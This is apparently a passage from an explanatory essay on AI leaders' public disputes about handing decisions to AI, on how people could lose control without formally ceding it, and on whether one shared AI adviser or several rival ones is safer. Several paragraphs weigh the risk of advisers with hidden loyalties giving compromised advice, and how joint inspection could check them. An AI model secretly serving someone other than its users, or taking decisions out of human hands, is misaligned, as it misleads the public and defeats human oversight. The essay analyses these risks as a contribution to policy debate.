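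Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. He also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

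Other AI leaders, without naming Anthropic, spoke against giving up control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied in a post that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He thought the Axios report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) pointed out that the post did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

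The executives may disagree less than they appear to. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rivals of using slogans about human control while changing little about what they build, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed. Their public statements also have a commercial purpose. Mills found that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing decisions to AI will strengthen the political backlash against it.

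The comparison with self-driving cars works best when people already share a goal. Nearly everyone on the road wants to avoid a crash, so it makes sense to ask which driver is safest. People agree less about who should have more money, and a record of safe driving would not qualify an AI to decide that. Many public decisions are partly about shared goals and partly about who gets what. An AI that assigns hospital beds, for example, completes a task but also decides which patients wait.

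People could also lose control without formally giving it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Suppose a health minister can't judge an AI's recommendation, and voters will blame the minister for any disaster that follows from ignoring it. The AI then in effect makes the decision, even though the minister signs the order.

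### One adviser or one for each side?

If the whole country used a single adviser, everyone would get the same forecasts and might argue less about facts. But anyone who secretly controlled the adviser could influence every voter and official at once. If it had a 10% chance of a hidden loyalty to someone other than its users, there would be a 10% chance that the whole country got compromised advice.

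If three companies build advisers independently and each serves a third of the public, the chance that at least one adviser has a hidden loyalty rises from 10% to 27%, but the chance that all three do is only 0.1%. On average, a tenth of the public gets compromised advice whether there is one adviser or three. With three, though, at least one is nearly always honest and could expose the others. This protection disappears if all three companies build on the same model and the hidden loyalty is in that model.

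In politics, people would probably choose advisers that favor their own side. Each side could then make a better case, find the weak points in its opponents' arguments and plan a better campaign. The persuasion experiments suggest this could happen, since the same chatbots argued effectively both for and against a higher minimum wage. The old conflict over the pipes would continue, but every side would have better arguments and might be more determined.

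The models of biased advice suggest that rival advisers are more useful to people who listen to more than one. A union member who heard only the union's adviser would miss this benefit.

As a compromise, the sides could share one adviser for forecasts and each keep their own for advocacy, much as opposing lawyers argue from the same evidence in court. They would then have to agree on who controlled the shared adviser. Shulman suggests a model for this in discussing AI in the police and the army. He wants rival factions to jointly inspect these systems and a large majority to approve the principles that govern them. He points out that elections already need supervisors from both parties, because nobody would trust supervisors from only one.

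The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, shows a drawback of this arrangement. It has six seats, no party can hold more than three, and most major decisions need four votes, so the commissioners often deadlock. If every change to a shared adviser needed similar approval, neither party could easily turn it against the other. But if the adviser's forecasts began to favor one party by mistake, that party's members could block the correction.
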